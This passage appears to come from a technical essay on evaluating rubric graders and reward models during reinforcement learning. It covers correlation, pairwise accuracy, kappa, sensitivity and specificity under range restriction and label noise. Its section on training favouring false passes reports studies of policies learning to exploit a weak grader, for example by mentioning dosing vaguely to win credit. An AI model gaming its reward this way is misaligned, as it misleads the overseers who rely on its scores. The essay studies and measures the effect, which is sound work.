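For r = 0.89 and u = 0.25, this gives 0.45, as in the table. The formula assumes that the restriction acts directly on one of the two correlated variables. Tighe and colleagues applied a correction of this kind to their simulation, where the restriction came from a third variable, the first sitting. They got 0.77, somewhat above the 0.704 they observed.

How the range shrinks can matter far more than that. In a simulation by Sackett and colleagues, two tests correlated at 0.50 among all candidates. Keeping the top half on one test reduced the correlation to 0.33. Keeping the top half on the sum of both reduced it to 0.05, because someone with a low score on one test could get through only with a very high score on the other. If a team kept the responses with the highest combined score from two graders and then measured agreement on them, the graders' correlation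 would also fall, possibly to near zero, even if neither grader had changed.

Machine-translation researchers ran into range restriction when they compared only the best systems. Their annual conference ranks automatic metrics by how well their scores for whole translation systems correlate with human scores. In 2019 the organisers reported that in seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation fell as they narrowed the comparison towards the four best systems, in some cases to zero or below. This suggested that metrics fail on high-quality translations. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, tested this by moving a window of four or eight systems from the worst to the best. They found no consistent trend with quality. Correlations were unstable for any small set of similar systems, good or bad, partly because four points are too few for a stable estimate. By the same reasoning,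 a policy whose responses are all equally mediocre would produce a low correlation too.

Correlation can also rise when systems vary more in quality. For English to German, a metric called YiSi-2 correlated with human scores at 0.92 across 22 systems but at −0.01 without two outlying systems, because it had detected little beyond one very bad system. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that, for language-model judges of search results, adding more systems of varied quality can raise the correlation even if the judge can't separate the best ones.

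A validation team can produce the same illusion by pooling checkpoints. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 0.25 within each of two checkpoints, and the late checkpoint is two points better on average. The grader with half a point of noise has a correlation of 0.45 within each checkpoint but 0.90 on the pooled sample. The pooled figure mostly reflects its ability to tell early responses from late ones. (Pooling easy and hard prompts has a similar effect.)

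### Three pairwise accuracies for binary verdicts

With binary verdicts, responses become alike as the pass rate π approaches 100%. The variance of the true labels is π(1 − π), which falls from 0.25 at a pass rate of 0.50 to 0.02 at 0.98. Over that range, the correlation between the expert and the lenient grader from the previous section, which has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, falls from 0.76 to 0.43.

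Pairwise accuracy is harder to define because most pairs of binary verdicts are ties, and papers use the name for quantities that move in different directions. The table compares two responses, drawn independently at the given pass rate, on one criterion.

| Pass rate, π | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that truly differ, half credit for grader ties | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
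| All pairs, matching ties count as correct | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Pairs that the grader separates, share ordered correctly | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Write s for sensitivity and c for specificity. When one response is a true pass and the other a true failure, the grader orders them correctly if it gets both right, which has probability sc = 0.76. It reverses them if it gets both wrong, with probability (1 − s)(1 − c) = 0.01. In the remaining 23% of cases it gives both the same verdict. Half credit for those ties brings the total to 0.76 + 0.115 = 0.875. In general,

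sc + ½[s(1 − c) + (1 − s)c] = (s + c) / 2

This is balanced accuracy, and the pass rate doesn't appear in it.

The second row adds the pairs that are truly tied. The grader matches a tie between two passes if it passes both or fails both, and likewise for two failures, so the accuracy is

2π(1 − π)sc + π²[s² + (1 − s)²] + (1 − π)²[c² + (1 − c)²]

At a pass rate of 0.98, 96% of pairs contain two passing responses. The grader gives matching verdicts on 90.5% of those pairs, so overall pairwise accuracy is near 0.90.

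For the third row, the grader separates a pair whenever it passes one response and fails the other, which has probability 2q(1 − q), where q is the grader's pass rate. Dividing the correctly ordered pairs by this gives

π(1 − π)sc / [q(1 − q)]

Out of 10,000 pairs at a pass rate of 0.98, the grader separates about 1,216. It orders 298 of them correctly and reverses 4. The other 914 are truly tied, and in nearly all of these both responses are good but the grader wrongly failed one. Accuracy falls from 0.78 to 0.25 because separated ties become much more common than real differences, while reversals stay rare.

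Mathur and colleagues found something similar for BLEU, a metric that scores translations by their overlap with a reference. When two translation systems differed significantly in BLEU but by less than three points, human raters found no significant difference in more than half the cases. When the difference was three to five points, about a quarter of the pairs were still of similar quality.

### What each tie convention rewards

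*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) introduced the version of pairwise accuracy that counts matching ties as correct, because ties had become common in translation data. Professional annotators gave equal scores to up to 53% of the pairs in the paper's data, mostly because neither translation contained an error. Deutsch et al. expected this share to grow as systems improved. The older statistics, all variants of Kendall's rank correlation, gave no credit for recognising a tie.

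In one of their examples, the human scores for six translations are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it misorders only the last two. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it scores the translations differently in all six pairs that humans tied. Tie-aware accuracy is 0.93 for the first metric and 0.60 for the second. Three variants that the translation conference had used over the years give the first 0.78 and the second a perfect 1.0.

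All three variants leave out pairs that humans score as equal, but they treat the metric's own ties differently. The variant used from 2010 to 2012 and again from 2017 to 2020 counts a tie as if the metric had ranked the pair in the wrong order, which penalizes coarse scoring. Deutsch and colleagues show that breaking ties at random could raise the score of a metric based on GPT-3.5 from −0.34 to about 0.15.

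The 2013 variant drops the metric's ties, which rewards a grader for scoring hard pairs as ties. The lenient grader would have an accuracy of 0.76 / 0.77, or 99%, at any pass rate.

From 2014 to 2016 the conference kept such ties in the denominator and scored them 0 on its scale from −1 to 1, which is the same as the half-credit rule on a scale from 0 to 1. The lenient grader would get 0.75 on the conference's scale, which equals its J. Under half credit, breaking ties at random doesn't change a grader's score on average, so the rule suits comparisons between coarse and fine scales.

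Some other definitions divide the credit differently. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) counts a full error when a reward model ranks a pair in the wrong order, and half an error when it ties two responses that truly differ or separates two that are truly equal. By this measure, the lenient grader's error falls from 11% to 5% as the pass rate rises from 0.50 to 0.98.

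Teams can also give half credit without intending to. Pairwise judges sometimes change their answer when the two responses swap places, so teams often test both orders and average the results. *Think Before You Score* (2026) points out that each inconsistent pair then scores exactly 50%. An accuracy of 80% could come from a judge that is always consistent but wrong on 20% of pairs, or from one that is inconsistent on 40% of pairs and right on the rest.

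Tie-aware accuracy is a reasonable choice for comparing graders on one sample, but it has the same weakness as raw agreement when ties dominate. At a pass rate of 0.98, a grader that passes everything would score 0.96, above the lenient grader's 0.90, although it never tells a good response from a bad one. It would score 0.50 if only truly different pairs counted and ties earned half credit. Deutsch and colleagues included a constant metric in their English to German comparison, where it scored 0.534 and the best real metric scored 0.605. They suggest breaking accuracy down into precision and recall for ties and for correct rankings. Their precision for correct rankings is the bottom row of the table above. Their recall for correct rankings is the top row with no credit for ties, and it stays at 0.76 for the lenient grader.

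Graders with continuous scores almost never produce exact ties, so tie-aware accuracy penalises them. Deutsch and colleagues correct this by treating any score difference below a threshold as a tie and choosing the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on the test data. They found that a threshold didn't transfer well between two years of Chinese to English data, and they suspect this was because ties had risen from 23% to 41% of pairs. The same thing can happen between checkpoints. If a team chooses a new threshold for each checkpoint, the threshold will tend to widen as true ties become more common, and part of the rise in accuracy will come from calling more pairs equal. Keeping the early threshold avoids that, though accuracy will still change with the share of ties.

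Correlations are also undefined when all the scores in a group are equal. If a team computes one correlation per prompt and averages them, every prompt on which all responses get the same score drops out. Deutsch and colleagues found that MaTESe, a translation metric with many ties, had a higher average correlation than Metric-X, which has few (0.281 against 0.270). But MaTESe's average covered only 773 source sentences, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773, Metric-X was ahead with 0.296. During training, every response passes on more and more prompts, so an average taken late in training may cover a small and unusual part of the prompts. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend listing such cases with their counts and marking them "NA" instead of silently dropping them or entering zero.

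### Quadratic weighted kappa

For ratings on an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5, Rao and Callison-Burch recommend a weighted kappa or another coefficient that takes the order into account. The common choice is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which has long been standard in automated essay scoring. It gives partial credit for near misses. On a scale with k levels, scores i and j earn a credit of

1 − [(i − j) / (k − 1)]²

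On a five-point scale, scores one point apart earn 94% of full credit, and scores four points apart earn none. QWK then corrects for chance in the same way as ordinary kappa, and the result simplifies to

QWK = 1 − (mean squared difference between the two scores) / (mean squared difference if the scores were paired at random)

The denominator equals the variance of the grader's scores, plus the variance of the experts' scores, plus the squared difference between their averages. QWK therefore depends on the size of the grader's errors relative to the spread of scores, and it falls when the spread shrinks but the errors don't. For the grader with half a point of noise, ignoring rounding to whole points, QWK is 0.89, 0.67 and 0.33 when the standard deviation of quality is 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*,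 cite an acceptance threshold of 0.70 for essay graders, which this grader would meet only at the widest of the three spreads.

QWK also falls if the grader scores every response too high by the same amount, which doesn't affect correlation. Adding half a point to every score lowers the last figure from 0.33 to 0.20.

Doewes and colleagues give several examples of this sensitivity. In one, two raters score three essays 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3, which gives a QWK of 0.50. If both raters give the last essay a 4 instead of a 3, QWK rises to 0.78, although their scores for the other two essays have not changed. The direct cause is the larger spread of scores. Doewes and colleagues attribute the change to the rating scale, but the formula above has no term for the length of the scale.

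Another example resembles a late checkpoint. Two lists of 1,000 scores consist almost entirely of 9s and have a QWK of only 0.49. (The paper puts their agreement at 99.8%, though the scores it prints differ in four places, which makes 99.6%.)

QWK also depends on where on the scale the scores pile up. On a scale from 0 to 3, Doewes and colleagues shifted more of the agreements to score 1 while holding exact agreement at 66%, and QWK fell from 0.765 to 0.599. Moving that large block of agreements to the end of the scale then raised QWK to 0.855, because the block was now further from the remaining scores. In a training run, QWK could stay high if the few remaining weak responses get the lowest score, and fall sharply if they score just below the top.

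A grader can also have a high QWK despite many small errors when scores are widely spread. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) tested models on French essays. A typical model reached a QWK of 0.89 but gave exactly the right score only 57% of the time. Human raters had a barely higher QWK, 0.91, but matched exactly 75% of the time. A one-point error lowers QWK only slightly when essays range from beginner to advanced, but it may be larger than any real difference among the responses of a well-trained policy.

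### Are pairwise labels balanced by construction?

Randomising the order of the responses in a pairwise comparison, as Norman and colleagues did with RewardBench, keeps the correct answers evenly split between "A" and "B" at any stage of training. Pairwise comparison may therefore seem to avoid the problems above.

The labels can be balanced between the two sides even when few pairs have a winner or the winners are only slightly better. With binary verdicts and a pass rate of π, the share of pairs that differ is 2π(1 − π), which falls from 50% at π = 0.50 to 3.9% at π = 0.98. If experts have to name a winner every time, they will choose more or less at random on the other 96%. The labels would still be balanced, but the lenient grader's accuracy would fall from 0.69 to 0.51 (0.875 on the pairs that differ and 0.5 on the rest).

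Discarding the tied pairs restores the steady 0.875. That figure helps check whether the grader has changed, but it doesn't show how much the grader's choices improve quality. *Rubric Curriculum RL* considers the expected gain in quality from letting a judge choose between two responses from the policy. It splits this gain into the judge's skill at ranking, weighted towards pairs with larger differences in quality, and how much the responses vary in quality. Pairs of equal quality add nothing, so if all responses are equally good, the gain is zero however skilled the judge is.

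For the lenient grader, the gain over picking at random is the share of pairs that differ times its pairwise accuracy minus one half, or share × (accuracy − 0.5). At a pass rate of 0.50, this is 0.5 × 0.375, so the grader's choices raise the pass rate by 19 percentage points. At 0.98, they raise it by 1.5 points. With graded scores, differences become smaller as well as fewer. When the standard deviation of quality falls from 1 to 0.25, the gain for the grader with half a point of noise falls from 0.50 points to 0.06, while its pairwise accuracy falls only from 0.85 to 0.65.

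Teams can keep the mix of pairs constant by using a fixed benchmark, but then the pairs no longer come from the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on such benchmarks may mislead when the current policy's outputs differ substantially from the benchmark's. Keeping only pairs with a large difference in expert scores, as the translation conference did in some years, selects the easy comparisons and leaves out the small differences that become typical late in training.

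Reporting accuracy separately by the size of the gap is more informative. With half a point of noise, the grader picks the better response 92% of the time when the true gap is one point, 76% when it is half a point and 64% when it is a quarter of a point. These figures don't depend on how common each gap is, so a drop at a given gap size suggests the grader itself has become less accurate. Noise in the expert scores weakens the test somewhat, because late in training more of the measured gaps will come from the experts' errors.

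## Class-conditional error rates and what makes them move

Unlike kappa, F1 and correlation, sensitivity and specificity don't change just because the pass rate rises. A team that measures both early in training and again later can treat any difference as a change in the grader only if the late failures are as easy to recognise as the early ones and the experts label both samples correctly. Training makes both conditions harder to meet.

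### The case for J

Collot and colleagues prefer J because people often use a judge to compare how frequently two models do something, and a judge with the same error rates on both models shrinks the true difference to J times its size. Of their two judges in the example with violations in 8.3% of responses, Judge A has a J of 0.61 and Judge B has a J of 0.49. If two models' violation rates differed by 10 percentage points, A would measure a difference of 6.1 points and B only 4.9. Yet B has higher raw agreement, macro-F1 (0.71 against 0.68) and F1 for violations (0.47 against 0.45).

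They also simulated 100,000 choices between judges. Each scenario had three judges and five models, with true violation rates between 1% and 50%. The best judge was the one whose verdicts ranked the models most accurately. They tested whether each metric, computed on a separate labelled sample, could be used to identify that judge.

| Metric used to choose | How often it picks the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
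|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Raw agreement | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

When violations made up 0.5% to 5% of the labelled sample, the loss from using raw agreement was more than twice as large as on balanced samples, while the loss from using balanced accuracy was only slightly larger.

The simulated judges are unlike the ones a team would normally choose between. Collot and colleagues draw each judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so half the judges are worse than guessing and J varies enormously. (The sample sizes are also uncertain. The main text gives 200 verdicts per model and 800 labelled examples, while the appendix gives 2,000 of each for the same results.)

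When candidates have similar values of J, sampling noise can matter more than the difference in J. The number of verdicts a judge needs to detect a small difference is proportional to q(1 − q) / J², where q is the share of responses it flags. In the 8.3% example, Judge B needs only about 2% more verdicts than Judge A, despite its much lower J. In another example from Collot and colleagues, violations make up 20% of the sample. Judge A catches 25% of them and clears 97.5% of the other responses, while Judge B catches 20% and clears all the others. They call A the better judge because its J is 0.225, compared with 0.20 for B. But A needs about 34% more verdicts than B to detect the same difference, because its false alarms add noise.

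The more serious problem for monitoring is the assumption that error rates stay the same across models, which Collot and colleagues list as a limitation. If the rates differ between an early and a late checkpoint, the measured change in pass rate is

Δq = J × Δπ + π × Δsensitivity + (1 − π) × Δfalse-pass rate

where J comes from the early checkpoint and π, outside Δπ, is the late pass rate. Suppose π rises from 0.90 to 0.92 and the early J is 0.75. An unchanged grader would measure a gain of 1.5 points. If its sensitivity also rises from 0.95 to 0.97, it measures 3.3 points, although the policy improved by only 2.

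### The failures that remain

Specificity is an average over many kinds of failure. Suppose a grader catches 95% of blatant failures and 50% of subtle ones. An early sample contains 200 blatant and 100 subtle failures, so the grader catches 190 + 50 = 240 out of 300, a specificity of 0.80. By the late checkpoint, the policy makes far fewer blatant mistakes, and the sample contains 20 blatant and 80 subtle failures. The grader now catches 19 + 40 = 59 out of 100. Its specificity has fallen to 0.59, although its catch rate for each kind of failure hasn't changed.

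Doctors know this as a spectrum effect. In 1978 David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described how the mix of patients in a study can distort the measured performance of a diagnostic test. In a well-known example from 1992, Lachs and colleagues showed that the sensitivity and specificity of a rapid dipstick test for urinary tract infection differ between groups of patients. A study that compares very healthy people with very sick ones will make a test look better than it is on ordinary patients.

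Testing a grader on deliberately created failures is the equivalent mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model that accepts only 2.0% of wrong answers on calibration sets where those answers are synthetic corruptions. A policy's own wrong answers may be much harder to spot.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that better models make subtler mistakes. In the study, 15 language models solved problems and then judged one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Gupta and Joshi cite this drop in specificity, from 0.68 to 0.17, in their survey. The contrast between these two generators is large, but specificity generally fell as the generator got stronger in all three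 subject areas and for nearly all the judges.

Harder problems are an unlikely explanation. Zhou and colleagues compared generators only on problems where each had produced at least one wrong solution, and they found no consistent relationship between problem difficulty and specificity. In their wrong solutions, weak models contradicted themselves or made other surface-level errors, whereas strong models tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. A separate model that checked the solutions for surface-level errors found fewer as the generators improved.

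Two things limit how far this result applies to training. The 15 generators are different models, many from different developers, rather than checkpoints of one policy. Gupta and Joshi also acknowledge that nobody has measured the effect directly in reinforcement learning with this kind of verifier, but they cite a study in which a reward model for reasoning steps lost accuracy as training proceeded.

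A rubric also often gives the grader information that these judges lacked. A criterion such as "states that the dose is 500 mg" contains the answer, so the grader only has to find it in the response. To apply "contains no medically incorrect statements", the grader has to know the medicine. In the rubrics used by Mahmoud and colleagues, criteria that require a specific assertion carry 49.4% of the weight, and criteria that require an independent check of correctness carry 3.6%. The drop from 0.68 to 0.17 probably applies more to criteria that require an independent check than to those that require a specific assertion.

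Sensitivity can also change, in either direction. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, it rose slightly as generators got stronger. But judges were much worse at recognising correct solutions to hard problems, often because they first worked out their own answer and got it wrong. Gupta and Joshi report from this work that judges rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Suppose a policy's early passes all come from the easiest quarter, and later a tenth come from the hardest and the rest still come from the easiest. The false-fail rate would rise from 0.6% to 5.4%, even though the grader hadn't changed. This increase matters a great deal for kappa because, late in training, kappa depends mainly on false fails.

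Pooling criteria from different categories creates another mixture. Mahmoud and colleagues report how often the policy satisfied each category of criterion before and after training. Their figures imply that safety disclaimers fell from about 9% to 6% of the failed rubric weight, while criteria that guard against errors rose from about 6% to 8%. These shifts are modest, so a large change in specificity in this run would have to come mostly from changes within categories. The shifts could be larger with other rubrics, which is a reason to calculate error rates by category as well as overall.

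### Labels that cover the whole response

The mix of failures can change even more sharply if experts give one verdict on the whole response and a team uses that verdict to test a grader for a single criterion. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies this case using AUC, the probability that a verifier scores a random success above a random failure, with half credit for ties. Collot and colleagues call AUC independent of prevalence, which is true if the failures stay the same.

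In one experiment, a model answered school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. A response succeeded only if the answer was correct and appeared in a box. Training raised the share of responses with a box from 42% to 98%, and the share that met both conditions from 30% to 65%. Over the same period, the box verifier's AUC for predicting overall success fell from 0.92 to 0.51, close to chance.

The box verifier still worked. Early on, only 16% of the failures already had a box, so detecting missing boxes was a good way to detect failures. After training, 96% of the failures had a box and failed because the answer was wrong. If x is the share of failures that already meet the criterion, a perfect checker for that criterion has

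AUC = 1 − x / 2

which gives 0.92 early and 0.52 late. In terms of verdicts, the perfect checker's apparent specificity falls from 0.84 to 0.04. When Cieślak and Łubiński compared successes only with responses that lacked a box, the learned verifier's AUC was 0.997 before training and 0.995 after.

If a team responds to the falling score by retraining the verifier on fresh responses, the verifier can get worse at recognising the failures it is supposed to catch. Cieślak and Łubiński found this in a study of electrocardiogram tasks, where the new data contained so few of those failures. Keeping them in the training data prevented the decline. For a rubric grader, the measurement problem is easy to avoid, since experts can label the same criterion that the grader judges, but they still need enough failures of that criterion to estimate specificity.

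### Training favours false passes

In the discussion so far, failures have become harder to detect only because the policy fixed the obvious ones. Training with a perfect grader would also leave subtle failures behind. An imperfect grader adds another effect. It rewards failures it wrongly passes more than failures it catches, so training makes the failures that fool this particular grader more common.

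For example, a grader might check whether a response "states the correct dose". At the start, three quarters of the failing responses don't mention dosing at all, and the grader passes 5% of them. The other quarter discuss dosing without giving the dose, and the grader passes 65% of them. The false-pass rate is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 65% = 20%. Discussing the dose vaguely earns more reward than ignoring it, so the policy learns to do that. Once three quarters of the failing responses discuss dosing vaguely, the false-pass rate is 50%, even though the grader passes each type of failure at the same rate as before.

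Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this effect by training Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science prompts, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. The four runs had identical training settings. Every 25 training steps, they graded the policy's responses to 300 test prompts and identified the newly credited criteria, which the training grader had failed at the previous checkpoint but now passed. They then calculated the share of those criteria, weighted by rubric points, that all three models on the reference panel rejected.

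| Training grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These figures should be conservative, because a new credit counts as wrong only if all three panel models reject it. In the medical setting with the weak grader, the original 7-billion-parameter policy and the larger ones with 14 and 32 billion parameters all started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

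The panel consists of language models, so it could make the same errors as the graders. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The policy trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450. These results support the panel's verdicts. HealthBench also uses a model to apply its rubrics, but physicians wrote the rubrics.

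Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36.0%, the grader gave credit when the response met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 34.6%, it credited the response with saying something it hadn't said, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or a match on the general topic. The proportions barely changed during training and were similar for both graders, although the weak one produced about seven times as many false credits. The policy seems to have triggered the same few kinds of mistake more often, rather than new kinds.

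### Could true new passes be drying up?

The false share of new credits can rise from 39% to 65% even if the grader passes failures no more often, because the share also rises when real improvements become rarer. For example, if 100 new credits early in the run include 39 false and 61 true ones, and a later interval has the same 39 false credits but about two-thirds fewer true ones, 21, then the false share is 39 out of 60, or 65%.

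The policy's improvement slowed during training. In the medical run with the weak grader, the reward from the reference panel rose from 0.246 to 0.299 in the first 50 steps, but stayed between 0.36 and 0.38 from step 250 to step 450. True new passes could still occur while the reward was flat, because the policy writes new responses at each checkpoint and can satisfy some criteria for the first time while losing others.

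Slower progress doesn't automatically raise the share of new passes that are false. The run with the strong grader slowed too. Its HealthBench score rose by 3 percentage points in the first 50 steps and made no net progress after step 300. If its true new passes had also fallen by two thirds while false ones stayed constant, a false share of 18% would have climbed to 39%. Instead, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

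This doesn't rule the explanation out for the weak grader. The policy trained with the strong grader kept improving for longer, so its supply of true new passes may have fallen less. The reported shares aren't enough to test this without the counts of true and false credits.

The widening gap between the weak grader's reward and the panel's is stronger evidence that the false-pass rate rose, because fixed error rates can't widen the gap. Mahmoud and colleagues also describe training as producing "more of the same" exploitation, which suggests the number of false credits grew. Fewer true new passes may explain part of the rise from 39% to 65%, but probably not all of it.

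A direct test would calculate the false-pass rate at a checkpoint, which is the share of panel-rejected criteria that the grader passes. A lack of true improvements wouldn't mechanically raise this rate. Calculating it for a second grader that wasn't used in training would help separate the two explanations for a rise. If failures have become subtler, the rate should rise for both graders. If the policy has learned the training grader's weaknesses, the rate should rise more for that grader than for the other.

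*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks a related measure, the "overclaim fraction", which is the fraction of criteria that the training grader passes and a stronger grader rejects. It grades the policy's responses with both graders every 20 training steps. If the denominator is all criteria, the overclaim fraction equals (1 − π) times the false-pass rate. With a fixed false-pass rate, it should fall as the policy improves, so a rise while π is also rising is a clear warning that the false-pass rate is increasing.

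*Rubric Dropout* also tracks the gap between the two graders' scores, and argues that a fixed bias can neither create nor remove a divergence between them. This is true of a bias that adds the same amount to every score. It isn't quite true of fixed error rates, which give a gap of

q − π = false-pass rate − (false-pass rate + false-fail rate) × π

For a grader with a false-pass rate of 20% and a false-fail rate of 5%, the gap falls from +7.5 points at a pass rate (π) of 0.50 to −3.8 points at 0.95. With fixed error rates, the gap can only fall as the policy improves. If the training grader becomes more generous relative to the stronger one while π rises, at least one of its error rates must have changed.

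### Errors in the expert labels

A change in measured specificity can also come from the experts. Suppose they wrongly fail 3% of true passes and never pass a true failure. Their mistakes are independent of the grader's, and the grader has a true sensitivity of 0.95 and a true specificity of 0.80. It correctly passes most of the responses that the experts wrongly failed, and each of those verdicts looks like a false pass. Its apparent specificity is

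[0.80 × (1 − π) + 0.05 × 0.03 × π] / [(1 − π) + 0.03 × π]

The denominator is the share of responses that the experts mark as failing, rightly or wrongly, and the numerator is the share that both the experts and the grader mark as failing.

| True pass rate, π | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True specificity | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Apparent specificity | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
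| Share of expert fail labels that are wrong | 3% | 11% | 36% | 60% |

At a pass rate of 0.98, a sample of 10,000 judgements contains 200 true failures and 9,800 true passes. The experts wrongly fail 294 of those passes, so more than half of their 494 fail labels are mistakes. The grader fails 160 of the true failures and about 15 of the mislabelled passes, so its measured specificity is 175/494, or 0.35. A team that saw specificity drop from 0.78 to 0.35 could easily conclude that the policy had learned to fool the grader. Measured sensitivity would stay at 0.95, because every response that the experts pass is a true pass.

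The bias can also go the other way if graders and experts make the same mistakes. For example, both might overlook a correct dose because the response gives it in unusual units. If the grader also fails all 294 responses that the experts wrongly fail, it agrees with them on 454 of their 494 fail labels. Its apparent specificity would then be 0.92, which is higher than the true value. Correcting the figure therefore requires knowing how often the grader and experts make the same mistakes, as well as the experts' error rate.

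An expert error rate of 3% isn't especially pessimistic. Gupta and Joshi report that wrong references affect 11% of solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of judgements on steps in maths solutions. They also cite a study which found that 16.4% of a set of answers marked wrong were correct. If 16.4% of fail labels were wrong in the example above, a specificity of 0.80 would appear as 0.68. These tasks have more definite answers than most medical rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel members with human experts and found a macro-F1 of only 79 to 81, which they describe as similar to the agreement between human raters on two rubric benchmarks.

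The experts' error rate may also change as passes become more common. In 2012 Brian Willis reported evidence that prevalence can affect the performance of diagnostic tests with an implicit threshold, where a reader judges what counts as positive. An expert who has read 50 good responses in a row might become less attentive, or start looking for faults to justify the work. Earlier responses don't affect a grader that sees each response in a separate call. If experts labelled early and late responses mixed together in the same session, without knowing which were which, any shift in their standards would at least affect both checkpoints.

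Checking the fail labels a second time takes little work when there are few of them. In the example, a second expert would review 494 judgements instead of 10,000. If that expert upholds every real failure and makes independent mistakes on 3% of the true passes, only about 9 of the 294 wrong labels remain, and apparent specificity returns to 0.77. The second expert should not know the first expert's reasons or the grader's verdict, because either could lead to the same mistake again. The review should cover all the fail labels, not just those where the grader disagrees, because reviewing only disagreements can remove errors that count against the grader but leaves the errors it shares with the experts.

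### Converting published error figures

Even when the labels are good, published figures may not be class-conditional rates. The "FP%" and "FN%" columns in the error table by Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, are shares of all judgements. Converting them requires the pass rate:

false-pass rate = FP share / (1 − π)

false-fail rate = FN share / π

The table doesn't give the pass rate for its sample. The paper's nearest figures are for the same untrained policy on other medical prompts. The policy earned 0.246 of the available reward when all three panel models had to judge a criterion met, and 0.292 in a separate breakdown that averaged over the judges. These figures are only a rough guide, because both weight criteria by rubric points and neither uses the error table's majority vote. A pass rate around 0.30 seems plausible. The conversion below also includes 0.50 to show how much the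 assumption matters.

| GPT-4o-mini on medical responses | π = 0.30 | π = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| False-pass rate, from an FP share of 10.3% | 14.7% | 20.6% |
| False-fail rate, from an FN share of 6.8% | 22.7% | 13.6% |
| Youden's J | 0.63 | 0.66 |

J hardly changes between pass rates of 0.30 and 0.50, but the grader goes from strict to lenient, where lenient means it is more likely to pass a failure than to fail a pass. The two error rates are equal at a pass rate of about 0.40.

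Gupta and Joshi repeat the 10.3% and 6.8% as evidence that rubric judges "fail mostly by accepting". Most of the grader's mistakes on this sample were false passes, but if the pass rate was near 0.30, that is only because there were many more failures for the grader to pass. The same grader's science figures, 19.8% and 4.4%, support their claim better. At a pass rate of 0.30, they convert to a false-pass rate of 28% and a false-fail rate of 15%.

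The difference affects what a team should expect later in training. If the medical grader's error rates at π = 0.30 stayed fixed while the policy improved to a pass rate of 0.80, false passes would fall to about 3% of all judgements and false fails would rise to 18%.

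## How grader errors enter the training signal

Late in training, most of a grader's mistakes are false fails. The harm they do depends on how training turns verdicts into updates. If the reward is a single pass or fail and the errors are random, a short derivation relates the harm to phi, the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the expert's.

### The gap between good and bad responses

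In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) treat training on one prompt as a choice between good and bad responses. The policy writes a good response with probability π, its pass rate on that prompt. The reward is 1 if the grader passes the response and 0 if it doesn't. The average reward is therefore the grader's sensitivity for a good response and its false-pass rate for a bad one, and the difference is J.

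GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from every response, which leaves this difference unchanged, and then divides by the group's standard deviation. In a large group, rewards that equal 1 with probability q have a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)), so

gap in expected advantage between good and bad responses = J / √(q(1 − q))

The denominator is always positive, so the sign of J sets the direction of learning. Rad and colleagues derive the speed of learning from this gap. In the notation used here, with η for the learning rate, it is

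rate of change of π = η × J / √(q(1 − q)) × π²(1 − π)²

π rises towards 1 if J is positive, falls towards 0 if J is negative, and has no tendency to rise or fall if J is zero.

In this model, any positive J eventually leads to perfect accuracy, so noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. The last stretch can be very slow, though. With a perfect grader, doubling the training time late in the run cuts the share of bad responses to a quarter. With any false fails at all, it only halves the share, and the share that remains is proportional to

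√(false-fail rate × (1 − false-fail rate)) / J

The lenient grader from earlier sections (sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.80) and a strict grader with those values swapped (sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.95) both have a J of 0.75. Late in training, the strict grader would leave about 1.8 times as many failures as the lenient one.

To test the predicted boundary, Rad and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen-2.5-3B on Python problems for two epochs, with different amounts of artificial error in the rewards. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was above zero and fell when J was below zero.

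The experiment gives less support to the claim that noise doesn't affect final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi's run with clean rewards scored 20.8. With J at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes. Longer training might have closed these gaps, but Gupta and Joshi point out that many training set-ups penalise the policy for drifting from the original model. Under such a penalty, the policy settles at a level that depends on J.

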